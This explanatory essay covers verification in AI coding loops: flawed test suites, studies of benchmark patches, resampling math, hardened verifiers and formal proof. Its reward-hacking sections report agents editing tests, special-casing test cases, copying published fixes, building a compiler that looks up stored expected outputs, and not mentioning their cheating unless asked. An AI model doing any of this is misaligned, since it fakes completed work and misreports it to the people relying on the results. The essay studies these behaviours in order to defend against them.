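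Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality, to see how much the elaborate search methods had contributed. It found correct patches for 3 defects, as many as AE and one more than GenProg.

They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and new tests that exposed its earlier mistakes. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The stronger verifier eliminated the false acceptances but didn't lead GenProg to a correct patch. One likely reason is that GenProg could express few of the correct fixes. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space. A language model can write a far wider range of fixes, so better tests should help it more. But a patch that deletes the code causing a failure will still pass any test suite that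 doesn't otherwise use that code.

### METR's study of maintainers

SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. It became a standard measure of how well AI systems repair software. Each task gives the model a real problem report and the code as it was before the repair. The model writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes tests that the model has not been shown.

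In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of whether maintainers of such projects would merge the patches that pass. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each maintainer decided whether to accept a patch or request changes, without being told who or what had written it.

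Human reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34 percent of tasks would score 50 percent.

On this scale, the pass rate under the benchmark's tests averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers would merge the patches, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

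The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone would allow a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap is therefore less certain than its standard error suggests, but it would still be large with a fairly different baseline.

When maintainers rejected a patch, they gave one of three main reasons:

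- the patch did not solve the problem or had bugs of its own;
- it broke other code;
- the code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two reasons describe ordinary false acceptances. A patch that maintainers reject only for quality may behave correctly, as the tests indicated, and fail only the maintainers' broader standard. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to do the main job. With Claude 4 Opus, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. GPT-5 was weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that many of the rejections were for functional errors, not style.

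The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. In a proposer-verifier loop, the maintainer's objections would go back to the model, so the merge rate could be considerably higher after a few rounds.

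The review also differed from normal practice because the maintainers worked on old versions of the code without their usual automated checks. They may have recognised some of the human patches. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches. The study covers three projects and one way of running the models, and newer models may do better. METR found some sign that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this weak evidence. The difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

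### "Solved" issues that behave differently

Maintainers judge patches on taste as well as behaviour. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked only at the behaviour of 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as correct. The patches came from three coding tools.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues first ran all of the project's tests, and 7.8 percent of the supposedly correct patches failed.

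They then built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found that 29.6 percent of the AI patches behaved differently from the human fixes. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't judge the other 51 because issue reports often don't fully specify what the program should do.

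If the sample is typical, about 11 percent of the passing patches are certainly wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. The true share is higher if any of the 51 unclear patches are wrong. It is still well below the half that METR's maintainers would have rejected. The difference makes sense because Wang and colleagues studied different tools and didn't count poor style as an error.

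One of the wrong patches closely resembles the deletions of 2015. In a certain mode, the mathematics library SymPy reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The AI patch switched off the check in that mode. This stopped the false errors, but the program now accepted coordinates that really were imaginary, a case that no test in the benchmark covered.

### Correct code that tests reject

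Reviewing patches that passed the tests can reveal false acceptances but not false rejections. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid work on only one task. The sample was small and not random.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports far more false rejections in an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the tasks.

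The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, was a test that required a specific implementation. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before the tests check its behaviour.

In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for something the description had left out. One SymPy task came from a change that fixed three faults, and its tests check for all three, though its description mentions only one.

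These percentages apply only to hard tasks. The 59.4 percent figure means that 82 of 138 tasks are flawed, which is about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks even if every other task is sound. Epoch AI, another research organisation, put the share of flawed tasks at only 5 to 10 percent.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the benchmark during training. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. An overly strict test therefore favors models that have seen the answer, because it rejects correct work from models that haven't.

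OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

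Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that are too weak. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the issue the engineers named most often was low coverage, which lets an incomplete solution pass. The agent-assisted review found low coverage in 4.1 percent. The top-scoring model passes 80.3 percent of the tasks and fails fewer than 20 percent, so if 30 percent are broken, some broken tasks can still be passed, and the model must have passed at least a third of them.

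Verifiers that researchers write from scratch have similar problems. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to restore scientific software that no longer ran and to rebuild industrial programs from public specifications, then graded the results with hidden verifiers. While building and checking these verifiers, the researchers recorded 28 defects, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and 2 caused incorrect work to be accepted. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model.

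They describe several ways in which the faults came to light:

- **Impossible thresholds.** They solved each case by the method that the specification prescribed and measured the error. In four cases, even the prescribed method could not meet the required accuracy.
- **Missing information.** Three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the reference answer. The reference used a scale factor that the specification had never defined.
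- **Self-confirming answers.** Where the reference program had also produced the expected answers, checking one against the other could never reveal a mistake. One timing error came to light only when three models produced the same logs, each one step earlier than the reference.

Agreement between models is a reason to investigate the verifier, but it doesn't prove the verifier wrong. In another case, four programs agreed with one another, but the reference was right.

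The two false acceptances were serious. One verifier gave full marks for passing 90 percent of cases, so a program that had to translate 13 circuit designs could still get full marks when a counterexample proved one translation wrong. The other verifier was supposed to test a fluid simulator, but a 134-line program that simulated nothing could pass by copying formulas from the specification and reporting its error as zero. The verifier used that reported number instead of calculating the error from the program's output.

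False rejections are more likely to be found than false acceptances, so the count of 24 to 2 doesn't mean they are twelve times as common. Someone will probably investigate when a strong model fails unexpectedly, but there is usually no reason to check a faulty program that passes. OpenAI's first audit has the same bias because it started from tasks that models failed.

### What property-based testing and fuzzing add

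Most of the false acceptances above came from inputs that nobody had tried. Property-based testing lets a computer choose them. The programmer states a condition that every output must meet, and a tool generates many random inputs and checks the condition on each. For the sorting function, a simple version looks like this:

```
repeat 300 times:
    xs = five random whole numbers from 0 to 9
    ys = sort(xs)
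    check that ys is in order
    check that ys contains each number as often as xs does
```

Nobody has to work out 300 expected answers by hand. About 70 percent of these lists contain a repeat, so the faulty function will almost certainly fail within the first few rounds. Many tools then shrink the failing input to a smaller one, such as [0,0], which gives the proposer a clearer counterexample.

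The result depends heavily on how the tool generates its inputs. If the five numbers ranged from one to a billion, repeats would be so rare that the faulty function would have only about a 3 in a million chance of failing at least one of the 300 tests. The 3/n bound applies here too, but only to the lists that the generator produces, which may be very different from those in real use. The check must also test the right condition. If it lacked its last line, the faulty function would pass no matter how many lists the tool tried.

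A well-chosen property can also reduce false rejections. Many tasks, such as making a timetable without clashes, have several correct answers. A test that checks for one specific timetable rejects the others, while a property that forbids clashes accepts them all. A property can still reject correct answers if the programmer includes an unnecessary requirement in it.

Fuzzing also generates inputs in large numbers, often by altering earlier inputs and keeping those that reach new parts of the program. In its basic form it looks for crashes and memory errors, so it needs almost no specification and is useful for finding security faults such as the ones CodeMender repairs. It would never catch the faulty sorting function, which returns the wrong list without crashing. Because a fuzzer steers towards unusual inputs, a long run without a crash doesn't show how often the program would fail in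 normal use. Programmers can also fuzz code that already has a formal proof, such as a verified version of the zlib compression library, to look for faults that the proof doesn't cover.

To find wrong answers, a fuzzer needs a reference to compare the program with. PatchDiff used the human fix as its reference and had a language model choose the inputs instead of a random generator. Of 133 patches that all the tools could in principle handle, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. Much of their failure was in producing tests at all, which Pynguin did for only 3 of the patches and CoverUp for 40. PatchDiff also had a finished human fix, which most loops lack because none exists when an AI is solving a new problem. An older version of the program can serve as the reference when a change is supposed to preserve its behaviour.

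Liu and colleagues used this kind of comparison to decide whether to accept a set of tools that an agent had built for programming industrial controllers. A fuzzer ran 300 random control programs on both the agent's system and a reference interpreter. The two agreed on 298, which counted as a pass. If the 300 programs were independent draws, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 2 percent for the kind of programs the fuzzer generates. The two disagreements are also potential counterexamples, which a stricter loop would have returned to the agent.

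## Repeated attempts and proposers that exploit the check

Loops are useful largely because they can retry. A proposer that solves a task one time in ten will probably solve it at least once in thirty attempts, and the verifier only has to pick out the attempt that worked. But each attempt is also another chance for a wrong candidate to pass. And a proposer that learns from its rejections may learn to pass the tests without doing the task.

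### The chance that an accepted candidate is right

Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is right, $f$ the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, and $r$ the share of right candidates that it rejects. An attempt can end in acceptance in two ways. Either the candidate is right and the verifier accepts it, which has probability $p(1-r)$, or it is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway, which has probability $(1-p)f$. The chance that an accepted candidate is right is therefore

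$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a test suite accepts 5 percent of wrong candidates and never rejects a right one. If half of the proposer's candidates are right, an accepted candidate is right with probability 0.5/0.525, or about 95 percent. If only one in a hundred is right, the probability is 0.01/0.0595, or about 17 percent. The test suite is the same, but wrong candidates are so common in the second case that those it accepts outnumber the right ones.

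False rejections make this worse. If the suite also rejected half of all correct candidates, the 95 percent would fall to 91. If it rejected all of them, everything it accepted would be wrong. A sound verifier has $f = 0$, so whatever it accepts meets the specification, however weak the proposer is.

The rate $f$ depends on the proposer as well as the tests. With the original three tests for the sorting function, $f$ is 1 if the proposer's wrong candidates are all `return sorted(set(xs))`, because that code passes every test. If they all sort in descending order instead, $f$ is 0, because the test with [3,1,2] catches them.

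### Why retrying lowers the quality of accepted changes

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a loop gets 2,000 easy tasks, on which the proposer succeeds half the time, and 2,000 hard tasks, on which it succeeds one time in a hundred, with $f = 0.05$ and $r = 0$ as before. After one attempt at each task, the verifier has accepted 1,000 right and 50 wrong changes for the easy tasks, and 20 right and 99 wrong changes for the hard tasks. About 13 percent of the accepted changes are wrong.

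If the loop instead retries each task until something passes, about 44 percent are wrong:

| Attempts allowed per task | Right changes accepted | Wrong changes accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 149 | 13% |
| 3 | 1,757 | 365 | 17% |
| 10 | 2,058 | 858 | 29% |
| No limit | 2,241 | 1,759 | 44% |

Changes accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong because the tasks still in the loop are increasingly the hard ones. The attempts are independent and the proposer doesn't get worse, so on any one task, a candidate accepted on the twentieth attempt is exactly as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. But the first attempt removes more than half of the easy tasks from the loop and only 6 percent of the hard ones. By the fifth attempt, 94 percent of the remaining tasks are hard, and more than half of the changes the verifier accepts on that attempt are wrong.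 On the tenth, about 82 percent of accepted changes are wrong.

A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to distrust the acceptance that ends it, so there is a best limit on the number of attempts even if computing is free. In this example, the best limit is four attempts if a wrong change does as much harm as a right one does good, and two if a wrong change does four times as much harm.

### Resampling with real test suites

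Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real code. Many researchers then hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by making enough attempts. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems that originally came with only a few tests per problem. They used those tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted solutions against a much larger set of tests for the same problems to see which were correct.

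Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed. For some of them, accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts. These models could not match GPT-4o on any computing budget, because more attempts don't make the solutions the verifier accepts more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues also gave each right solution a value of 1 and each false acceptance a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. The problems were mostly either easy or very hard for a given model, as in the example above. But the decline was much more gradual for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

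These models are old now, but the argument doesn't depend on them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts. Write $a = p(1-r)$ for the chance that an attempt produces a right, accepted candidate, and $s = a + (1-p)f$ for the chance that it produces any accepted candidate. If the loop draws $N$ candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random, it ends with a right answer with probability

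$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction $a/s$ is the acceptance formula from above, and the bracket is the chance that at least one attempt passes. With more attempts the bracket approaches 1, so the success rate levels off at $a/s$. The success rate on the hard tasks in the example would never exceed 17 percent.

The formula also implies that false acceptances hardly matter when $Nf$ is small. Compared with a verifier that rejects the same right candidates but never accepts a wrong one, the loss is at most $Nf$. With $f = 0.05$ and three attempts, the loss is at most 15 percentage points, and usually much less.

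Iyengar tested the approach on published results for mathematics, science and coding problems. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 percent of them. The real figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helped less than expected because it tended to fail on the same problems.

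He also found that $f$, the share of wrong solutions that are accepted, rises with the proposer's ability. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes look more like correct code, but it makes fewer of them, so a smaller share of its accepted solutions can still be wrong, as Stroebl and colleagues found. For example, suppose the weak model is right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent. With Iyengar's values of $f$, about 12 percent of the weak model's accepted solutions would be wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's.

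An operator therefore can't measure a test suite's false-acceptance rate once and reuse the figure after switching to a better model. For verifiers that return a score, Iyengar could remove most of the effect by choosing a new threshold for each model, but a pass/fail test suite has no threshold to adjust. His method estimates the error rates from a small set of labelled tasks, then decides how many attempts to make, which models to use, and how much checking to do. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. Sometimes the best choice was not to verify. When a coding agent had only one attempt per task, filtering its patches through an AI verifier lowered the share of solved tasks from 32.5 to 25.1 percent because the verifier rejected correct patches.

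### Reward hacking on impossible tasks

So far each attempt has been a fresh draw, with the same $p$ and $f$ every time. A proposer that reads the tests, or gets feedback on its failures, can change its approach, and some changes raise the chance of passing without raising the chance of being right. Reward hacking means satisfying the check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. In coding it takes a few general forms:

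- changing the tests, or interfering with how they compare results;
- writing code that recognises the test cases and treats them specially;
- finding a finished solution and copying it;
- building only what the tests exercise.

Isolating the grader deals with tampering but leaves the other forms open.

Reward hacking is hard to count because someone normally has to judge whether each pass was honest. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by making it impossible to pass honestly. It altered the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For the sorting function, the description would require keeping every number, while a test would require [2,2,1] to become [1,2]. The instructions told agents to follow the description and to stop and explain the fault if they found a faulty test. In the formula, $r$ is 1, so every accepted candidate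 is wrong.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of SWE-bench tasks with one altered expected value in the tests, and 54 percent of those with two tests that contradicted each other. On short contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks with one altered value. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider variety of methods.

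Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on contest problems than on the larger SWE-bench tasks. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with a strict one. On SWE-bench, the same kind of change reduced the rate from 66 to 54 percent.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) repeated the contest-problem version with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22 percent), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8 percent and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7 percent. Sonnet ranks between the other two in ability, so cheating did not simply rise or fall with ability. All the passes came from code that treated the altered test as a special case. No model edited the tests, although the setup allowed it.

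In 16 of the 55 cheating runs that Ghosh examined, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. An agent that can read the tests can work out what will pass without feedback. The number of consecutive failures beforehand didn't distinguish cheating runs from the others.

These rates measure how often models cheat when they can't succeed honestly, so we can't infer much from them about how often an ordinary acceptance comes from cheating. They are relevant to real test suites that reject correct work, like those in OpenAI's audits, because an agent facing such a suite also has to choose between following the description and passing the test.

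### Code that passes one feature at a time

A proposer can also fail the task without obviously cheating. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete systems, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see the full specification and a set of tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test used both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a correct system would pass both sets.

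Nearly every agent scored close to 100 percent on the visible tests, whatever its ability, but the hidden scores were often much lower. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the best model had one.

In the most extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs and looked them up. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The agent was part of a search that kept several candidates. An earlier candidate was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the search chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

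Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often the agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test and 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap", but part of it probably arises because large systems are hard to build. Their own experiment suggests this. When they added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 to 9 points, which means the agent could do the work once the tests covered it. For the compiler, however, the gap grew by 25 points.

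### What test rewards teach

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes using reinforcement learning to train one of its models to repair software, with the test result as the reward. The model increasingly took shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Its pass rate could stay high while the share of passes achieved without shortcuts fell sharply late in training.

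The team then added a monitor that read each run's commands, file accesses and network requests and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. Reviewers, themselves AI agents, looked for new shortcuts after each stage of training and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

| Training | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut | Passed in total |
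|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| With the monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so anyone looking only at test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. However, the same monitor was used to penalize the model during training and to classify passes as clean. If the model learned shortcuts that the monitor missed, the table counts passes that used them as clean.

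Copying an existing fix is an unusual hack because the copied code may well be correct. An operator who only wants the bug repaired might not mind. But a pass obtained this way is useless as a training reward or a measure of ability, because a new problem has no published fix to copy.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of copying accounted for much of the cheating on public benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they confirmed cheating in 24 percent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73 percent of those that Claude Fable 5 passed, but only 11 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The runs had different settings and network access, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the model,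 but they are evidence against the idea that more capable models inevitably cheat more.

Weak tests can also reward wrong code that no one intended as a hack. In a preregistered experiment, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 extra tests per task. He repeated the comparison five times, with 400 training steps each.

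The weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. Yet on tasks outside the training set, the copy trained on the stronger tests was only 0.20 points better, and the difference was below 0.75 points with 95 percent confidence. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48 percent were wrong, and many of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests.

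A test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out over training as random noise would. It did little harm because the wrong answers that earned rewards were already common before training, and their share of the rewards stayed roughly constant. The training method compares answers to the same task in groups of eight and favors those with higher rewards. If a right answer and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either over the other. Training clearly favors wrong code only when all the passing answers are wrong, which happened in about 12 percent of the groups that had any passing answer.

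Two other small models gave broadly similar results, but Zhang limits the claim to models of about this size, short tasks and 400 steps. Qwen's model was an agent with tools and a network connection, so it had far more ways to exploit the reward, and the problem did grow during its training.

Accepted errors also end up in datasets that developers use to train later models. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 successful repairs from the training data of an open coding model. In 19.4 percent, the repaired program behaved differently from the reference fix on a case the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. An AI review judged 6.9 percent of the repairs wrong, and other reviews gave figures from 6.4 to 10.5 percent, but no person labelled the cases.

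More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported evidence that, in Ghosh's summary, reward hacking learned in real coding environments could generalise to broader misbehaviour. If so, a false acceptance during training could affect much more than the code in question. Zhang's finding of little harm doesn't contradict this result. He points out that the wrong programs in his experiment look like honest attempts, without the element of cheating that mattered in Anthropic's. A model rewarded after accidentally dropping duplicates may learn something quite different from one rewarded after editing the test.

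### Held-out tests

A proposer can't fit its code to tests it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on impossible tasks fell almost to zero. The design partly guarantees this, because an agent that can't see the altered test can't know which wrong answer it requires. Hiding the tests also reduced performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored performance, but agents could still write special cases for them.

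As a compromise, the proposer can work with visible tests, with a separate hidden suite run at the end. How much the hidden suite helps depends on what the loop does when a change fails it. In the example with 4,000 tasks and no limit on attempts, suppose the hidden suite catches nine in ten of the 1,759 wrong changes and rejects no right ones. If the loop discards every change that fails, about 176 wrong changes remain alongside 2,241 right ones, and the share that is wrong falls from 44 to 7 percent.

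Suppose the loop sends each failure back for another attempt until a candidate passes both suites. The hidden suite is then part of the retry loop, and $f$ becomes 0.005. The loop ends with 3,328 correct changes and 672 wrong ones, or 17 percent wrong. That may be a good trade where mistakes do little harm. However, the calculation assumes that the hidden suite's results don't influence the proposer's later attempts.

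### Hardened verifiers

Operators can also look for gaps in the verifier before a proposer finds them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a loop that automates this search. One model tries to pass a task's verifier without solving the task, another repairs the verifier, and a third checks that honest solutions still pass. The loop used Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger Gemini model then attacked the hardened verifiers. On 77 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, the stronger model's attacks succeeded in 16.7 percent of attempts, down from 39.2 percent before hardening. With three attempts at each task, it still broke 30.3 percent of the tasks, down from 55.8 percent. The loop can only repair weaknesses that its own attacker finds.

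*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models, and honest agents still solved the tasks about as often as before. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent, according to Rajan. A weaker model can protect a verifier against a stronger one, which is encouraging because the strongest proposer will often have no stronger model to check it. But a 12 percent success rate is high if the attacker can retry.

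A check's result against one attacker is also weak evidence of how it will do against another. Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and counted an attack as successful if the patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 percent of the tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 percent over three runs with the same instructions and tests.

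Repairs to a test suite can introduce new errors. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9 percent of the new tests failed on the correct patch. Adding them unchecked would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections. Where a known correct solution exists, running each new test on it catches these faulty tests.

Blocking one known exploit may leave another way to the same information. Luo and colleagues repaired tasks that gave agents access to the reference solution. One repair stopped the recorded exploit but left the solution reachable by a different route. They now accept a repair only after new agents have attempted the task and judges have examined every pass. None of the agents reached the protected information after the final repairs, though this result covers only three case studies.

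### Limits on feedback

Limits on attempts and feedback hinder honest repairs as well as cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions modestly raised both the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, from 80 to 83 percent, and the cheating rate on impossible tasks, from 33 to 38 percent. Most of the cheating happened without repeated feedback, which fits Ghosh's finding that agents often wrote the special case early.

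Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person reduced cheating more. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. In the pseudocode for a basic loop, only the verifier can answer "cannot tell". These results suggest that the proposer should have that option too, even though it would lead to a few unnecessary requests for help.

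A one-sentence warning can also reduce cheating. Ghosh tried adding different sentences to Claude Sonnet 5.5's instructions and tested each on the same 60 impossible tasks. The model cheated on 22 tasks with no added sentence, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 when told that a person would review the work or that the session was recorded, and 1 when told not to write special cases for tests. Its success on the ordinary tasks didn't change measurably. This was one small study of one model, on short problems.

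Ghosh also asked the agents for a final report on what they had changed. In all 55 cheating runs, the agent named the special case. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs. Asking takes very little effort, so a loop could do it before every merge. Using the answers as a training signal would be risky, though. Ghosh cites earlier work in which models trained too hard against a monitor kept cheating and learned to hide their intentions.

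## Formal proof as the verifier

Better tests accept fewer incorrect programs, but a loop that keeps retrying may still find one that passes. A sound verifier never accepts a program that violates the specification, however many times the loop retries, and formal proof is the main way to get such a verifier. The proposer supplies a program and a proof that it meets the specification on every permitted input, and a small proof checker verifies each step.

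A formal specification usually has two parts. The precondition says which inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition says what the output must be like. A candidate $c$ is correct if it finishes on every permitted input and

$$\forall x: \; Pre(x) \Rightarrow Post(x, c(x))$$

Tools differ in how much of the proof the proposer has to write. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the proposer writes the whole proof, and a core program called the kernel checks it. In Dafny or Verus (which verifies Rust programs), the proposer adds hints to the code, and an automatic solver looks for the rest of the proof.

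### A specification for sorting

For sorting, the usual requirement (ordered, and a permutation of the input) becomes a postcondition if we count how often each value $v$ occurs:

$$\forall xs: \; \text{ordered}(c(xs)) \;\land\; \forall v: \; \text{count}(v, c(xs)) = \text{count}(v, xs)$$

To see where a proof fails for the function that drops duplicates, it helps to write the function out in small steps. Suppose it sorts everything after the first element and then inserts the first element in its place. The faulty version of the insertion looks like this, where `::` puts an element at the front of a list:

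```
insert(x, [])      = [x]
insert(x, y :: ys) = x :: y :: ys         if x < y
                   = y :: ys              if x = y
                   = y :: insert(x, ys)   if x > y
```

The proof that the output is in order goes through in every case. The permutation half needs a lemma, which is that inserting $x$ raises the count of $x$ by exactly one. For the empty list the count goes from 0 to 1. If $x < y$, the new list has one more $x$ at the front. If $x > y$, the lemma for the shorter list `ys` gives the result. But if $x = y$, the function returns the list unchanged, and the proposer would have to prove

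$$\text{count}(x, y :: ys) = \text{count}(x, y :: ys) + 1$$

No number equals itself plus one, so no valid proof exists, and the checker will reject any attempt. A proof assistant also shows the statement left to prove, which points the proposer to the faulty line. If that line returns `x :: y :: ys` instead, the case is easy and the proof is complete.

Here the leftover statement is plainly false. Often, though, a stuck proposer can't determine whether the program is wrong or it just hasn't found the right proof.

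### Rice's theorem

The verifier needs a proof because no algorithm can read any program and decide whether it sorts correctly. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

No verifier can always tell whether a program sorts correctly. Given any program $Q$, we can build a new program that runs $Q$, discards the result, and then sorts its input correctly. The new program is a correct sorting function exactly when $Q$ eventually stops. A verifier that could always recognise correct sorting functions could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

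A proof checker avoids the problem because it only has to check mechanically whether a given finite proof is valid, without deciding whether the program is correct. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, call this advantage "sound acceptance, not complete decision". The checker will reject a correct program if nobody can supply a proof of it, just as the kernel in proof-carrying code rejected safe packet filters that came without one.

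Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for the 189 tasks of Verina, a set of small programming problems in Lean. In 60 percent of the tasks, the program passed every test, but the model could not prove it either correct or incorrect, with up to 50 attempts at each. Many of these programs are probably correct, and a loop that required a proof would have rejected them all.

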